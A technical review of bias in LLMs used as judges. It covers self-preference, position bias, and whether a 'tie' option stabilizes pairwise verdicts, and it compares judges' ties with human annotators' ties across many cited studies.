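A study confined to near ties can't show that self-preference concentrates in them, because it has no pairs in which one answer is clearly better for comparison. But Yang and colleagues did vary the score gap that counted as a near tie for their two most extreme judges. LongCat's self-preference was +0.336 when they required identical scores, +0.307 at the usual threshold of 0.25, and +0.266 when they allowed gaps of up to 0.75. Claude's was −0.214, −0.228 and −0.196 at the same thresholds.

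The decline for LongCat is in the direction expected under concentration, but the evidence is weak. Each judge's 95% interval at the usual threshold covers all of that judge's other estimates. A constant bonus would also produce a decline. The widest limit, 0.75 points, is only slightly larger than the scoring models' average disagreement of 0.54 points, so even that set contains mostly near ties.

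A better test could use the same models and questions. Each judge would compare its own answers with rival answers that scored two or three points higher or lower. Researchers could then estimate, in log-odds, the bonus the judge gives its own answers at each score gap, as they would estimate a slot bonus.

### Reference judges

*Beyond the Surface* uses pairs of any quality and subtracts a reference rate. The three reference models were GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3, and their majority agreed with human annotators on 74 of 100 sampled pairs. If $d$ is the quality gap in favor of the judge's own answer and $c$ is the judge's bonus for having written it, both in log-odds, the expected score for a pair is

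$$\sigma(d+c) - \sigma(d).$$

This corrects for quality, but the score still depends on how evenly matched the models are. With $c = 0.4$, it is 10 percentage points for equal answers and 1.5 points at $d = 3$.

In the published results, Qwen2.5-32B and the reasoning model QwQ-32B each judged their own answers against those of Llama 3.1 70B. Qwen2.5-32B chose its own answer 62.8% of the time, 2.6 points above the reference rate of 60.2%. QwQ chose its own 93.0% of the time, only 0.6 points above its reference rate of 92.4%. The gaps are similar in log-odds (0.11 for Qwen2.5-32B and 0.09 for QwQ), although QwQ appears much less biased in percentage points. Both gaps are small enough to be due to chance, and averaging over many questions can distort log-odds differences. Still, the example shows that a model that wins nearly all its comparisons has little room to display self-preference in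 percentage points.

Random judging creates the opposite problem. In the same paper, Qwen2.5-0.5B exceeded its reference rate against Llama 3.1 70B by 41.7 points. The researchers conclude that smaller models have more self-preference, but random choice could also produce a gap this large. If the reference judges gave a model 5% of the wins and it chose at random, it would pick itself 50% of the time and exceed its reference rate by 45 points without favoring either answer.

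### Questions with a correct answer

The answer to a math problem can be checked without relying on reference judges, which can share each other's preferences. In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) gave 11 judges math, coding and multiple-choice questions and compared their answers with those of seven other models. They analyzed pairs in which exactly one answer was correct.

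The strong models' self-preference was mostly justified. When Qwen2.5-72B picked its own answer to a math problem, that answer was the correct one 96.6% of the time. But on the few problems where its answer was wrong and the rival's was right, it still picked its own 86% of the time.

Repeated errors would explain the 86% more simply than self-preference that extends well beyond near ties. A model that misinterprets a problem will probably misinterpret it again when judging, and will then favor answers with the same mistake, whoever wrote them. The study left out pairs where both answers were right or both were wrong, so the quality gap in the remaining pairs is large by any standard that values correctness, and the result doesn't show how the judges treated equally correct answers.

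Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested that explanation. They took questions on which the judge's own answer had lost to a rival's and replaced the judge's answer with a losing answer from another model. If $s$ is the probability that the judge votes for the inferior answer, the measure of self-preference is

$$s(\text{own inferior answer}) - s(\text{another model's inferior answer}).$$

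Across 37,448 comparisons, this baseline accounted for 89.6% of the self-preference that earlier methods would have reported. On math problems, Llama 3.1 70B voted for its own wrong answers with an average probability of 28.3%, but the probability was slightly higher for other models' wrong answers. The results were similar, though less precise, when the substitute had to contain the same wrong answer as the original.

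About half of the experiments still showed significant self-preference after the correction, and some of the effects were large. On a multiple-choice test, Llama 3.3 70B favored its own wrong answers over other models' wrong answers by 23 percentage points. On math, Qwen2.5-72B did so by 20 points, though it had only 20 wrong answers to judge. Most of these judges are small or date from 2024, so the 89.6% figure may not apply to current ones.

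The effect of reasoning before the verdict also depends on the type of pair, perhaps because reasoning can help a judge find a mistake and near ties may not contain one. Chen, Wei and colleagues found that reasoning reduced the judges' preference for their own wrong answers. Roytburg and colleagues found no consistent benefit with the baseline in place. On near ties, Yang and colleagues found that reasoning sometimes increased self-preference slightly, while making the judge choose a winner on each of five criteria reduced self-preference by an average of 31.5% across four judges.

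In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) had judges check each answer against yes-or-no criteria instead of giving an overall verdict. The criteria included whether the answer contained any commas and whether its code passed a given test. A program supplied the correct verdicts. The researchers then divided the rate at which a judge wrongly passed its own failing answers by the rate at which it wrongly passed those of unrelated models.

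On coding questions, most of the 12 judges had ratios above 1, and GPT-5's was 20. GPT-5's verdicts were 97% accurate, so it rarely passed other models' failing code, and dividing by that small rate produces a large ratio. A strong model's bugs may also be harder to spot than a weak model's, though Pombal and colleagues report that self-preference persisted after they controlled for difficulty. On simple writing instructions, only two judges had ratios clearly above 1.

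They found that, on the writing instructions, self-preference was much stronger when judges compared two answers directly than when they checked answers against criteria. Dropping criteria on which the judges disagree can also reduce it. This suggests that much of the bias occurs in contested verdicts, where even a constant bonus for the judge's own answer would have the most effect.

### The same answer before different judges

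Two papers from autumn 2026 compare how different judges rate the same answer, and they reach opposite conclusions. In the medical study, Ansari and colleagues subtracted the rank that a judge gave its own answer from the average rank that the other seven judges gave it. All eight judges ranked their own answers higher than the other judges did, by 1.22 places on average. An answer moves up one place for each of its seven rivals that it beats, so 1.22 places is equivalent to about 17 percentage points of head-to-head wins.

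Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, reanalyzed 21,828 choices that Laurito and colleagues published in 2025. Five models wrote descriptions of products, research papers and films, and the same five then chose between each description and one written by a person. All five strongly preferred text written by models. They chose GPT-4's product descriptions 77–95% of the time, while people chose them 36% of the time. But after adjusting for each writer's overall appeal and each judge's overall preference for model text, a judge picked its own model's text only 1.9 percentage points more often than expected (95% interval −0.8 to 4.6), so the data show no detectable self-preference. Żatuchin, who runs a company that measures how AI systems describe brands, discloses that the question bears on its business.

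A small extension of the logistic model helps to compare these studies with the one on near ties. Let the appeal of answer $i$ to judge $k$ be

$$q_i + a_i + c_k,$$

where $q_i$ is the answer's measured quality and $a_i$ is any further appeal that it has for all judges. The bonus $c_k$ applies only when judge $k$ wrote the answer. Yang and colleagues matched answers on $q$, so their score still mixes the bonus with differences in $a$. Ansari and colleagues and Żatuchin compared judges on the same text, which removes both $q$ and $a$ and leaves the bonus.

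A judge can therefore have a negative self-preference score by one method and a positive score by the other. Suppose every judge favors Claude's answers slightly less than the answers' ratings suggest, but the gap is smaller when Claude is the judge. Claude would then pick its own answers too rarely among near ties, yet still rank them higher than other judges do. This may be why Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest score on near ties while both Claude models in the medical study favored themselves. But the medical study used newer Claude models and different questions, so the two results may not conflict.

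The medical study and Żatuchin probably disagree because their tasks differ. The formula doesn't explain the disagreement, since both isolate the bonus. In Żatuchin's study, the model and the person had described the same product from the same facts, so a judge had little to agree or disagree with. Medical answers can recommend different treatments, and a model's own answer contains the advice it would also favor as a judge. Żatuchin found a premium of 14.8 points in an older set of results from Tan and colleagues, in which models answered questions using passages that they or other models had written. There too, a model's own passage tended to match the answer it would have given without the passage.

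The models that judged the product descriptions were also older, from 2024 or earlier, while the medical study used models from 2026. Żatuchin's method would have detected a five-point premium 97% of the time, but it provides little evidence about smaller ones.

The medical rankings allow a rough check on whether closeness to rival answers explains the size of the bias. Converting the self-win rates to average ranks shows that the other judges ranked both GPT-5.6 Sol's and Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers at about 4.7 out of eight. Sol ranked its own answers at 1.7 on average, and Gemini ranked its own at 4.0. Both had similar numbers of rivals just above them, so Sol must give its own answers a larger bonus than Gemini does.

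Other judges already ranked Claude Opus 5's answers at about 2.0, so it could raise them by only one place, and it did so almost every time. Its measured bias of 0.97 places may therefore understate the bonus it gives its own answers. Qwen 3.8 27B's answers were so far behind that even a sizable bonus might not have lifted them past a rival. Differences between judges on this measure therefore reflect both the strength of each judge's bias and how close its answers were to its rivals' answers.

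Strict rankings also force every judge to order answers it might otherwise rate as equal. The physicians' review of the answers is incomplete, so a judge that ranks its own advice higher may sometimes be right.

### Familiar writing or a known author

A judge could favor its own answers without recognizing them. Wataoka and colleagues proposed in 2024 that judges prefer text they find predictable, whoever wrote it. The usual measure is perplexity. For a text of $n$ tokens, to which the judge assigns probabilities $p_1, \ldots, p_n$ as it reads, perplexity is

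$$\exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \ln p_t\right).$$

A model usually generates tokens to which it assigns high probability, so its own answers usually have low perplexity for it. Self-preference may be a side effect of a preference for such familiar text. If so, it should extend to answers from similar models and weaken when someone rewrites the answers in another style.

There is some evidence for both predictions. In *Beyond the Surface*, DeepSeek-V3 rewrote both answers in each pair in the same lively style. When Llama 3.1 8B was compared with the 70B model from the same family, the rewriting reduced the 8B model's excess over the reference rate from 18.7 to 7.2 points. This drop fits the familiarity explanation, but the bias could also have weakened because the rewriting removed clues to authorship.

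The medical study had two models from each of four companies. On average, judges ranked the two answers from their own company's models 1.27 places higher than judges from other companies did. Ansari and colleagues caution that this average includes each model's ranking of its own answer. It still implies that judges strongly favored the other model from their company, because without that preference the average would have been about 0.6.

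The two published averages can be used to roughly separate a model's preference for its own answer from its preference for its sibling's. Let $E$ be the number of places by which a model favors its own answer, and $S$ the number by which it favors its sibling's, both relative to judges from other families. The family average is $(E+S)/2 = 1.27$. In the main measure, one of the seven other judges is the sibling, so $E - S/7 = 1.22$. If the family average weights both judges equally, then $E \approx 1.4$ and $S \approx 1.2$. Most of what looks like self-preference would then be a preference for the family's way of writing or its medical views.

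Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, argue against familiarity as the explanation for self-preference. They had ten models each choose 20 story elements from a list of 200 ready-made sentences, such as descriptions of a character or event, and then score all the selections. Writing style could not affect the scores because the models wrote none of the text. Their choices were still recognizable, since a simple classifier matched selections to the correct model 50.7% of the time.

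Seven of the ten judges gave their own selections higher average scores. But after the researchers controlled for how good each model's selections were and how harshly each judge scored, the average difference was +0.003 points on a seven-point scale, excluding two judges that gave everything nearly the same score. Including those two raised the difference to +0.18, but the average effect was not significant in a statistical model that let the bias differ between judges.

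Chae and colleagues conclude that familiarity wasn't an important cause, because each judge's own selections should have been the most familiar to it. This is a weak test of the perplexity explanation, which concerns how predictable the wording is. None of the judges had written the sentences, which all came from the same list.

The second half of the study shows that telling the judge who wrote a selection affects its score even when the content doesn't change. The researchers matched selections that the judge had scored similarly without knowing their source. They then labeled each one as "your own selection" or as the work of "another language model", sometimes falsely. The "own" label raised scores by 0.43 points relative to the other label. True authorship made almost no difference, but matching the selections by their earlier scores guaranteed that result.

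In a follow-up test on research proposals, overall scores were also higher under the "own" label, by 0.20 points on a ten-point scale, but feasibility scores were lower. In the medical study, however, showing each answer's author by name reduced self-preference slightly, by 0.09 places. One possible reason is that a name such as "GPT-5.6 Sol" identifies an answer as the model's own less directly than the words "your own" do.

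The matched story selections differed by at most 0.25 points in the judge's own blind scores, less than the 0.43-point effect of the label. If a system compared two such selections by score and told the judge which one was its own, the label would often determine the winner.

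## What changes when the judge may answer "equal"

Under forced choice, a judge that sees no difference between two answers must still pick one, and their order may determine which it picks. In November 2026, Zarei and colleagues tested whether letting the judge answer "equal" fixes this. They gave the same judges the same pairs of news summaries with and without a tie option.

### The news summaries

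The researchers took 200 science articles from *The Guardian* published between July and October 2025, recent enough that the models had probably not seen them in training. Four open-weight models (GPT-OSS-120b, Kimi K2, GLM-4.5-Air and Qwen3-235B) summarized each article, which gave six pairs of summaries per article and 1,200 pairs in all. The judges were GPT-4o-mini, GPT-5-mini, GPT-OSS-120b and DeepSeek V3.1. Each judge compared every pair in both orders under two prompt layouts, with the article either before or after the summaries.

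The researchers first had to control for length, because the longer summary won about 74% of decided pairs among the first drafts. They set a target for each summary of a tenth of the article's length. A program counted the words in each draft and sent it back with the count, the target and the difference until the draft was within 10% of the target. All but four of the 800 summaries reached that range. The longer summary then won only 57% of decided pairs, and winners were on average about one word longer than losers, down from 13 or 14.

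Some of the original 74% was probably deserved, since GLM's median first draft was less than a quarter of the target length.

When length was controlled, order had a large effect. The table shows how many pairs reversed under forced choice, split by the slot that won both times.

| Judge | Article first: first slot | Article first: second slot | Summaries first: first slot | Summaries first: second slot |
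|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 11% | 17% | 10% | 36% |
| GPT-5-mini | 15% | 12% | 8% | 40% |
| GPT-OSS-120b | 19% | 6% | 11% | 12% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 52% | 1% | 7% | 26% |

The totals range from 24% to 53%. In seven of the eight settings, the judge favored the slot next to the article, which is the first slot when the article comes first and the second when it comes last. The exception was GPT-4o-mini with the article first. GPT-OSS-120b favored the second slot only slightly when the article came last. DeepSeek switched from favoring the first slot to favoring the second when the article moved to the end, although the summaries were the same. Studies that report opposite preferences for the same judge may therefore differ partly in how they arranged the prompt.

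Even within one layout, a constant slot bonus doesn't explain GPT-4o-mini's verdicts. With the summaries first, rerunning an identical prompt changed only 1.6% of verdicts. If the model had a fixed preference for the second slot, that much noise could produce first-slot reversals on at most about 3% of pairs, but they occurred on 10%. GPT-4o-mini must have favored the first slot on some pairs and the second on others, as GPT-4 did on MT-Bench.

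### Position as a fallback

Zarei and colleagues checked whether the reversed pairs were the ones with the most similar summaries. They measured similarity of meaning with embeddings, which represent a text as a list of numbers, and similarity of structure with graphs of who did what to whom. Reversed pairs had an average embedding similarity of 0.876, compared with 0.868 for consistent pairs, a difference of about a tenth of a standard deviation (Cohen's d of about 0.11). On the structural measure, d was only 0.04.

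They thought nearly all the summaries were so close that the judges had little basis for choosing between them and fell back on position. They concluded that reversals don't come from an especially difficult subset of pairs.

The similarity result is weak evidence either way, because similar wording is not the same as similar quality. Two summaries may differ only in a number that one gets wrong, and summaries with little wording in common may be equally useful. The pooled average also combines settings with different results. In the three settings where more than 45% of pairs reversed, the reversed pairs were more similar by about 0.02, or roughly a quarter of a standard deviation. In the other five, the difference was below 0.01 and sometimes in the opposite direction.

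The fallback reading is a version of the growing-bias hypothesis. The researchers would have needed some pairs with a clear quality gap to test it, because a constant bonus would also reverse many verdicts on pairs of similar quality.

### The tie option by itself

The next table shows what happened when the judges could answer "Equal".

| Judge | Layout | Reversals, forced choice | Reversals, tie option | Half ties | Stable ties | Consistent winners, tie option |
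|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Article first | 28% | 24% | 14% | 5% | 57% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Summaries first | 46% | 42% | 1% | <1% | 57% |
| GPT-5-mini | Article first | 27% | 13% | 26% | 13% | 48% |
| GPT-5-mini | Summaries first | 49% | 32% | 25% | 5% | 38% |
| GPT-OSS-120b | Article first | 25% | 14% | 24% | 8% | 53% |
| GPT-OSS-120b | Summaries first | 24% | 18% | 13% | 3% | 66% |
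| DeepSeek V3.1 | Article first | 53% | 70% | <1% | 0% | 30% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | Summaries first | 33% | 31% | 0% | 0% | 69% |

Reversals fell in seven of the eight settings. But total disagreement between the two orders, which counts both reversals and half ties (pairs called a tie in only one order), rose in six. GPT-5-mini with the article first is typical. Its reversals fell by half, but 26% of pairs were half ties, so total disagreement rose from 27% to 39%. The share of pairs on which it picked the same winner in both orders fell from 73% to 48%.

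A half tie is a milder failure than a reversal, so adding the two together makes the tie option look a little worse than it should. If a win for the first slot scores 1, a tie 0 and a win for the second slot −1, the earlier formula for $b$ gives a slot preference of size 1 for a reversal and ½ for a half tie. By this measure, the tie option had little effect. For the three judges that used it, the average slot preference rose in some cases and fell in others, by no more than about four percentage points in any setting.

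When these judges called a tie, they called one again after the answers were swapped only 28% to 49% of the time. This range excludes the setting in which GPT-4o-mini returned just 11 tie verdicts. Noise explains some of the inconsistency, since GPT-5-mini and GPT-OSS-120b changed 11–15% of their verdicts when they received the same prompt again.

DeepSeek answered "equal" in only one of its 2,400 swap tests, yet with the article first its reversals rose from 53% to 70%. The prompt with a tie option also left out the forced-choice prompt's instruction to pick the "marginally" preferred summary if the two were very close. The change in wording affected GPT-4o-mini too. With the summaries first, it answered "equal" on only 0.5% of calls, but the first slot's share of its verdicts rose from 37% to 60%, so it went from favoring the second slot to favoring the first. Comparing the two prompts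 therefore measures the effect of the new wording as well as the new option.

Judges with a tie option also give inconsistent verdicts on other material. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), Feng, Wang and colleagues collected six answers to each of 650 questions. In the easy set, the answers came from six models of very different strength. In the hard set, they all came from Gemini 2.5 Flash. From the easy set to the hard set, the share of pairs that ended in a reversal or a half tie rose from 7% to 25% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best judge, and from 16% to 50% for GPT-4o-mini. A constant bonus, a growing one or noise could each cause this rise, but it shows that offering a tie doesn't make verdicts on close pairs stable.

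### Written reflection on each criterion

Zarei and colleagues got better results by having the judge write an assessment of each summary before comparing them. Each assessment covered one summary's factual consistency, informativeness, coherence and fluency, without naming a winner. The judge then read both assessments and gave a separate verdict on each criterion. It used the same assessments for both orders, so they could not depend on which summary came first.

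Combining these written reflections with the tie option produced the lowest disagreement in all eight settings, between 11% and 36%. Disagreement was 44% to 65% lower than when the judge compared the summaries criterion by criterion with neither aid. The tie option alone lowered disagreement in only six of the eight settings, and reflection alone lowered it in only five.

These reductions look larger than they would against ordinary judging because the baseline forces a choice on each criterion. The judge must name the more fluent of two summaries, though both may be perfectly fluent, and GPT-4o-mini reversed on up to 82% of such comparisons. Compared with a forced choice of the better summary overall, the combination reduced disagreement by 21% to 66% in seven of the eight settings. In the other, GPT-4o-mini with the article first, disagreement rose from 28% to 36%.

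Feng and colleagues tried a related remedy, in which the judge wrote one set of criteria for each question and used it for every pair of answers. This reduced disagreement by 16%. They attribute the improvement to a reduction in "situational preference", the judge's tendency to change criteria depending on which answers it sees. Both remedies settle some of the judge's reasoning before it sees the pair in a particular order, which may be why they help.

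Low disagreement is a poor goal by itself, because a judge that always answered "equal" would have none. With reflection and the tie option, the judges in the news study gave stable ties on 51–67% of comparisons and picked consistent winners on only 9–29%. With reflection but no tie option, they picked consistent winners on 37–73%.

Whether this loss matters depends on how many of the lost winners were guesses. If a judge has no preference between two summaries, a forced choice should produce at least as many reversals as consistent winners, because random guessing gives equal numbers and favoring one position gives more reversals. So if the tie option removed only guesses, reversals would fall at least as much as consistent winners did. For GPT-OSS-120b, the two fell about equally, reversals by 37–38 percentage points and consistent winners by 34–37. For GPT-5-mini, reversals fell by 23–27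 points and consistent winners by 52–58. So on at least a quarter of all comparisons, GPT-5-mini stopped picking a winner that it had been picking consistently rather than by guessing. These preferences may have been trivial and deserved to become ties, or they may have reflected real differences that the tie option concealed. The study has no human labels that could settle this.

Results also varied widely by criterion. GPT-5-mini returned stable ties on 92–98% of comparisons for coherence and fluency, which is plausible for summaries by modern models. On informativeness, where summaries of equal length can still cover different facts, GPT-OSS-120b picked a consistent winner 65–66% of the time and DeepSeek 54–69%. The overall share of winners is therefore low largely because the summaries differed little on some criteria. Disagreement was also highest on informativeness, with a median of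 43% across the settings, compared with 4% for fluency.

These results allow a rough version of the earlier test for telling the two hypotheses apart, which checks whether the winners that judges still name split evenly between the slots. GPT-OSS-120b's winners did in both layouts, and DeepSeek's did when the summaries came first. But GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5-mini still named the second slot two to three times as often as the first, so their slot preference evidently extended beyond the pairs they called ties. The test is imperfect because the prompt's instruction to use ties "sparingly" may have led the judges to name winners even when they were uncertain.

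### Tie rates depend on the judge and the prompt

With the same news summaries and overall-preference prompt, ties ranged from 0% of calls for DeepSeek to 26% for GPT-5-mini. The range is far wider on other tasks. In *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models*, Ocampo, Nyiranziza and Ceolin (2026) had 12 open-weight models compare 13,952 pairs of short debate arguments and answer A, B or Tie. One prompt gave a bare instruction, another added three worked examples (one for each answer), and a third listed criteria and told the model to think step by step. The table shows how often five of the models called a tie when judging logical quality.

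| Model | Bare instruction | With examples | With criteria and reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 81% | 1% | 92% |
| Mixtral-8x22B | 51% | 12% | 15% |
| Command-R-104B | 12% | 28% | 6% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 12% | 20% | 7% |
| Llama-70B | 2% | 4% | 1% |

Human annotators had judged 14% of these pairs equal. The examples reduced ties for some models and increased them for others, so there is no simple correction for the format.

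Adding examples to the prompt turned most of Mistral-7B's ties into choices based on position. It chose the second argument in 95% of the comparisons on logic and the first in 85% of those on rhetoric, although people had chosen the two positions about equally often. Across the three kinds of quality tested, its verdicts matched people's more often with the examples than with the instruction alone (39% compared with 27%), but the correlation between its ranking of the arguments and the human ranking fell from 0.23 to 0.08. The results varied a lot between the three, but choosing a winner by position seems to damage a ranking more than declaring an uninformative tie.

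Reasoning effort can change a single model's tie rate. On 50 of the news articles, GPT-OSS-120b declared a tie on 12.7% of calls at low effort, 5.8% at medium and 2.3% at high. Zarei and colleagues ran the low and high settings only once each. More reasoning may help the model find more real differences, or it may only give the model more reasons to pick a side.

A judge with a tie option could also show self-preference by calling fewer ties when one of the answers is its own. GPT-OSS-120b, the only judge that had also written summaries, didn't do this. Its tie rate was one to three points higher on pairs that included its own summaries.

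### Ties from coarse scores

Judges that score answers separately can produce ties without comparing the answers. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, introduced earlier for its judge with only about 20 distinct scores, measured how many of these ties were false, using GPT-5 as the judge and a reference label for each answer's quality.

Scoring each answer separately produced a tie on 59.8% of 7,000 pairs. GPT-5 called a tie on 3.9% of the same pairs when it compared the answers directly and could choose a tie. Of the roughly 4,190 pairs with tied scores, 3,662 had different reference labels, so about 87% of the score ties were false by that standard. Direct comparison named a winner on 97.9% of those 3,662 pairs and was right 78.5% of the time. Its accuracy rose from 66.3% when the difference in labels was small to 94.1% when it was large.

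Direct comparison had the opposite fault on equal pairs. GPT-5 named a winner on more than 60% of the roughly 520 pairs where both the scores and the reference labels were tied, although it was free to call a tie. It called about 273 ties in total, and about 77 of them were on pairs with tied scores but different labels, which leaves at most 196 for the pairs that were tied on both.

Direct comparison works better than separate scores for choosing the better of two answers. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, direct comparison achieved 61% of the improvement that perfect selection would bring over a random pick, while separate scores achieved 21%. About 500 very easy pairs raised both figures. Neither format worked well for deciding whether two answers are equal.

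The two formats also agree less when answers are close. Feng and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro's separate scores and direct comparisons agreed 69% of the time on the easy set and 33% on the hard one, about the rate expected if both verdicts were picked at random from three options.

*TrustJudge* (2025) makes scores less coarse by calculating each one from the probabilities the judge assigns across the whole scale. Two answers whose most probable score is 8 can then receive different scores if the judge assigns a higher probability to 9 for one of them.

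### Ties inferred from reversals

Many researchers never offer a tie option and count reversals as ties instead. In *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) did this when they had four small models (3 to 8 billion parameters) choose which of two passages was more relevant to a search query. Human assessors had graded one passage in every pair as more relevant than the other. The models reversed on 24% to 45% of the pairs, and the researchers took each reversal to mean that the model treated the passages as equally relevant.

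All of these inferred ties are false according to the human grades. Even when one passage was among the best available and the other was irrelevant, the models changed their choice when the order was swapped in nearly a third of pairs. But when they chose the same passage in both orders, it was the better one 85–93% of the time.

On about 75% of the reversed pairs, the models also gave more than 95% probability to their choice in both orders, which means a log-odds above about 2.9. If the first slot won both times, $d+b$ and $b-d$ are both above 2.9, so $b$ is too. The models strongly preferred one slot on those pairs, whereas a judge with no preference of any kind would have $d$ and $b$ near zero, and calling both cases a tie hides that difference.

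In *Pair Difficulty Matters*, Brocai and Becker (2026) defend the practice. Giving each answer half a win for a reversal affects a ranking the same way a tie does, and they read a reversal as a sign that the pair was "too close to score". They ran swap tests with six judges on 200 school texts that teachers had compared for readability and on 200 graded student essays. The table shows how often three of the judges picked the same text in both orders, for the quarter of readability pairs with the smallest gap in teachers' ratings and the quarter with the largest.

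| Judge | Closest quarter | Furthest quarter | Correlation with human ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 66% | 96% | 0.83 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 72% | 90% | 0.69 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 9% | 46% | 0.68 |

Their reading is reasonable for GPT-5.4-mini, since it rarely reversed on texts that people found clearly different. It fails for Gemma, because the pairs that were furthest apart were not too close to score, yet Gemma reversed on 54% of them, almost always in favor of the first slot.

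Gemma's ranking was nevertheless almost as accurate as GPT-5.4-nano's. Brocai and Becker explain this with the Bradley-Terry model. At a gap of $d$, the right verdict is $e^d$ times as likely as the wrong one, so a verdict on a distant pair contains much more information about the ranking than a verdict on a close pair. Gemma's reversals canceled out, and its remaining verdicts, concentrated among the distant pairs, were enough to order the texts roughly. Across the 12 combinations of judge and text collection, the accuracy of a judge's ranking had a correlation of 0.90 with the judge's consistency on distant pairs and 0.25 with its consistency on close pairs. The second correlation could be chance. False ties therefore do the most harm on clear pairs, and a ranking can still be accurate with many of them on close pairs.

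These swap tests provide nearly enough data to tell a constant bias from a growing one, because the quality gap is based on human judgments and covers a wide range. But the paper reports the split between first-slot and second-slot reversals only for all gaps combined. The results do confirm that the bias depends on the material. When GPT-5.4-mini reversed, it favored the first slot 97% of the time on the readability texts and 3% on the essays.

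The two papers also disagree about how ties affect a ranking. *TrustJudge* treats ambiguous ties as the cause of contradictions such as A tying with B and B with C while A beats C. Brocai and Becker reply, in effect, that such a pattern can be correct, because two differences in quality, each too small to notice, may add up to a noticeable one.

### Explicit ties and what they hide

An explicit tie in both orders is better evidence of equality than a reversal. In the news study, pairs with stable ties had an average embedding similarity of 0.893, compared with 0.865 for pairs on which the judge named a winner in both orders (Cohen's d = 0.38). The difference between reversed and consistent pairs was smaller (d = 0.11). Similarity is an imperfect measure of equal quality here too, but the tie verdicts were at least related to how similar the texts were.

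The common rule of counting every pair without a consistent winner as a tie doesn't distinguish stable ties from reversals. When the article came first and the judge could answer "Equal", this rule would give GPT-5-mini a tie rate of 52%, although only 13% of pairs were stable ties. DeepSeek's tie rate would be 70%, almost all from reversals, although DeepSeek answered "Equal" in only one of those 1,200 swap tests.

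A tie option means the judge no longer has to guess. Judges that use it produce fewer reversals, and if they have also written down their assessments beforehand, their ties mostly remain when the answers swap positions. The option doesn't remove position bias, which can still appear as half ties or in the winners the judge names. The DeepSeek and Claude judges tested by Zhao and colleagues called a tie on every pair of identical plain answers, but their verdicts depended on order once one copy carried citation-like decoration.

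Letting a judge answer "equal" can also hide its inability to tell a better answer from a worse one, as can telling it to disregard some feature of the answers. A swap test can't detect the resulting false ties, because a judge that misses the difference in one order will usually miss it in the other.

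## How judges' ties compare with people's

Researchers usually look for false ties by comparing a judge's ties with human verdicts. This works well only if people call a tie because two answers are equally good, but people often call ties for other reasons.

### What a human tie records

Voters on Chatbot Arena can call a draw instead of picking a winner. Rating systems borrowed from chess treat a draw as evidence that the two models are equally strong, and move their ratings closer together. Tang, Zhang and colleagues questioned this in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (2025), using 106,000 votes on text models, 24,000 on search agents and 30,000 on models that read images. Draws made up roughly 30–40% of each set.

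Four rating systems processed the votes in order, predicting each result from the ratings so far. Leaving draws out of the rating updates improved accuracy by a relative 0.5–3.0% on average, depending on the system, even though the systems still had to predict draws. Leaving out the same number of votes at random made almost no difference. The absolute gains are small. On the search data, for example, Elo's accuracy rose from 43.9% to 45.0%.

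GPT-4.1 then rated the questions from 3,000 of the text votes for difficulty and subjectivity, on a scale from 0 to 5. Draws were over a third more likely on the easiest questions (risk ratio 1.37) and the most objective ones (1.35). This makes sense, because almost any model can answer an easy question, and an objective question leaves less room for answers to differ. The gap between the two models' ratings had almost no effect. Even among the tenth of votes with the largest gaps, the risk ratio was 0.89–0.96.

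The weak link between ties and ratings is partly to be expected. In the Davidson model, if equally rated models tie 35% of the time, models 200 Elo points apart still tie 31.5% of the time, a ratio of 0.90. At 400 points apart, the rate falls to 24%.

Tang and colleagues' results concern whether two models are equally strong, not whether two particular answers are equally good. A strong model and a weak one can both correctly name the capital of France, and their answers should then be judged a tie. Two equally strong models can give one right answer and one wrong answer to a hard problem. The results are therefore no reason to discard human ties when testing a judge, but they do suggest that the right number of ties depends on the questions.

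People may also reject both answers. Chatbot Arena has separate buttons for "tie" and "both are bad". In *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) analyzed 1.26 million votes on pairs of models whose versions never changed. Between May 2023 and August 2024, the share of "both are bad" votes for the same pair of models rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, while the share of ties stayed flat. The extra votes came from people who would earlier have picked a winner. If researchers merged the two buttons into a single "tie" label, human ties would appear to rise even though the models hadn't changed.

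Annotators also disagree about when to call a tie. In *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026), five people compared the same 120 pairs of answers. In 63% of their disagreements, one person had called a tie and the other had picked a winner. The researchers didn't ask for reasons, so a tie doesn't necessarily mean the annotator thought the answers were equally good.

### Scoring a judge on three verdicts

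A judge with a tie option sorts each pair into one of three classes: X wins, Y wins or tie. The simplest score is the share of pairs on which the judge and a person choose the same class. Deutsch, Foster and Freitag (2023), in *Ties Matter*, proposed this score for machine translation, where researchers test automatic metrics against human ratings. They call it pairwise accuracy:

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{C + T_{hm}}{C + D + T_h + T_m + T_{hm}}.$$

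Here $C$ is the number of pairs on which the person and the metric pick the same winner, and $D$ is the number on which they pick opposite winners. $T_{hm}$ is the number of pairs that both call a tie, $T_h$ is the number that only the person calls a tie, and $T_m$ is the number that only the metric calls a tie.

Translation researchers had mostly used versions of Kendall's $\tau$, a rank correlation. None of these versions rewarded a metric for correctly predicting a tie, and some could be gamed. When a metric gave every translation of a sentence the same score, $\tau$ was undefined and evaluators dropped that sentence. Rounding a metric's scores until the hard sentences dropped out could improve its result.

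Ties are very common when people rate translations. In the English-German data from 2022, people's ratings tied on 53% of pairs, usually because neither translation contained an error. A metric that called every pair a tie would be useless, yet its accuracy would be 53.4%, compared with 60.5% for the best real metric. Deutsch and colleagues suggest also reporting tie precision, the share of the metric's ties that people also call ties, and tie recall, the share of people's ties that the metric finds.

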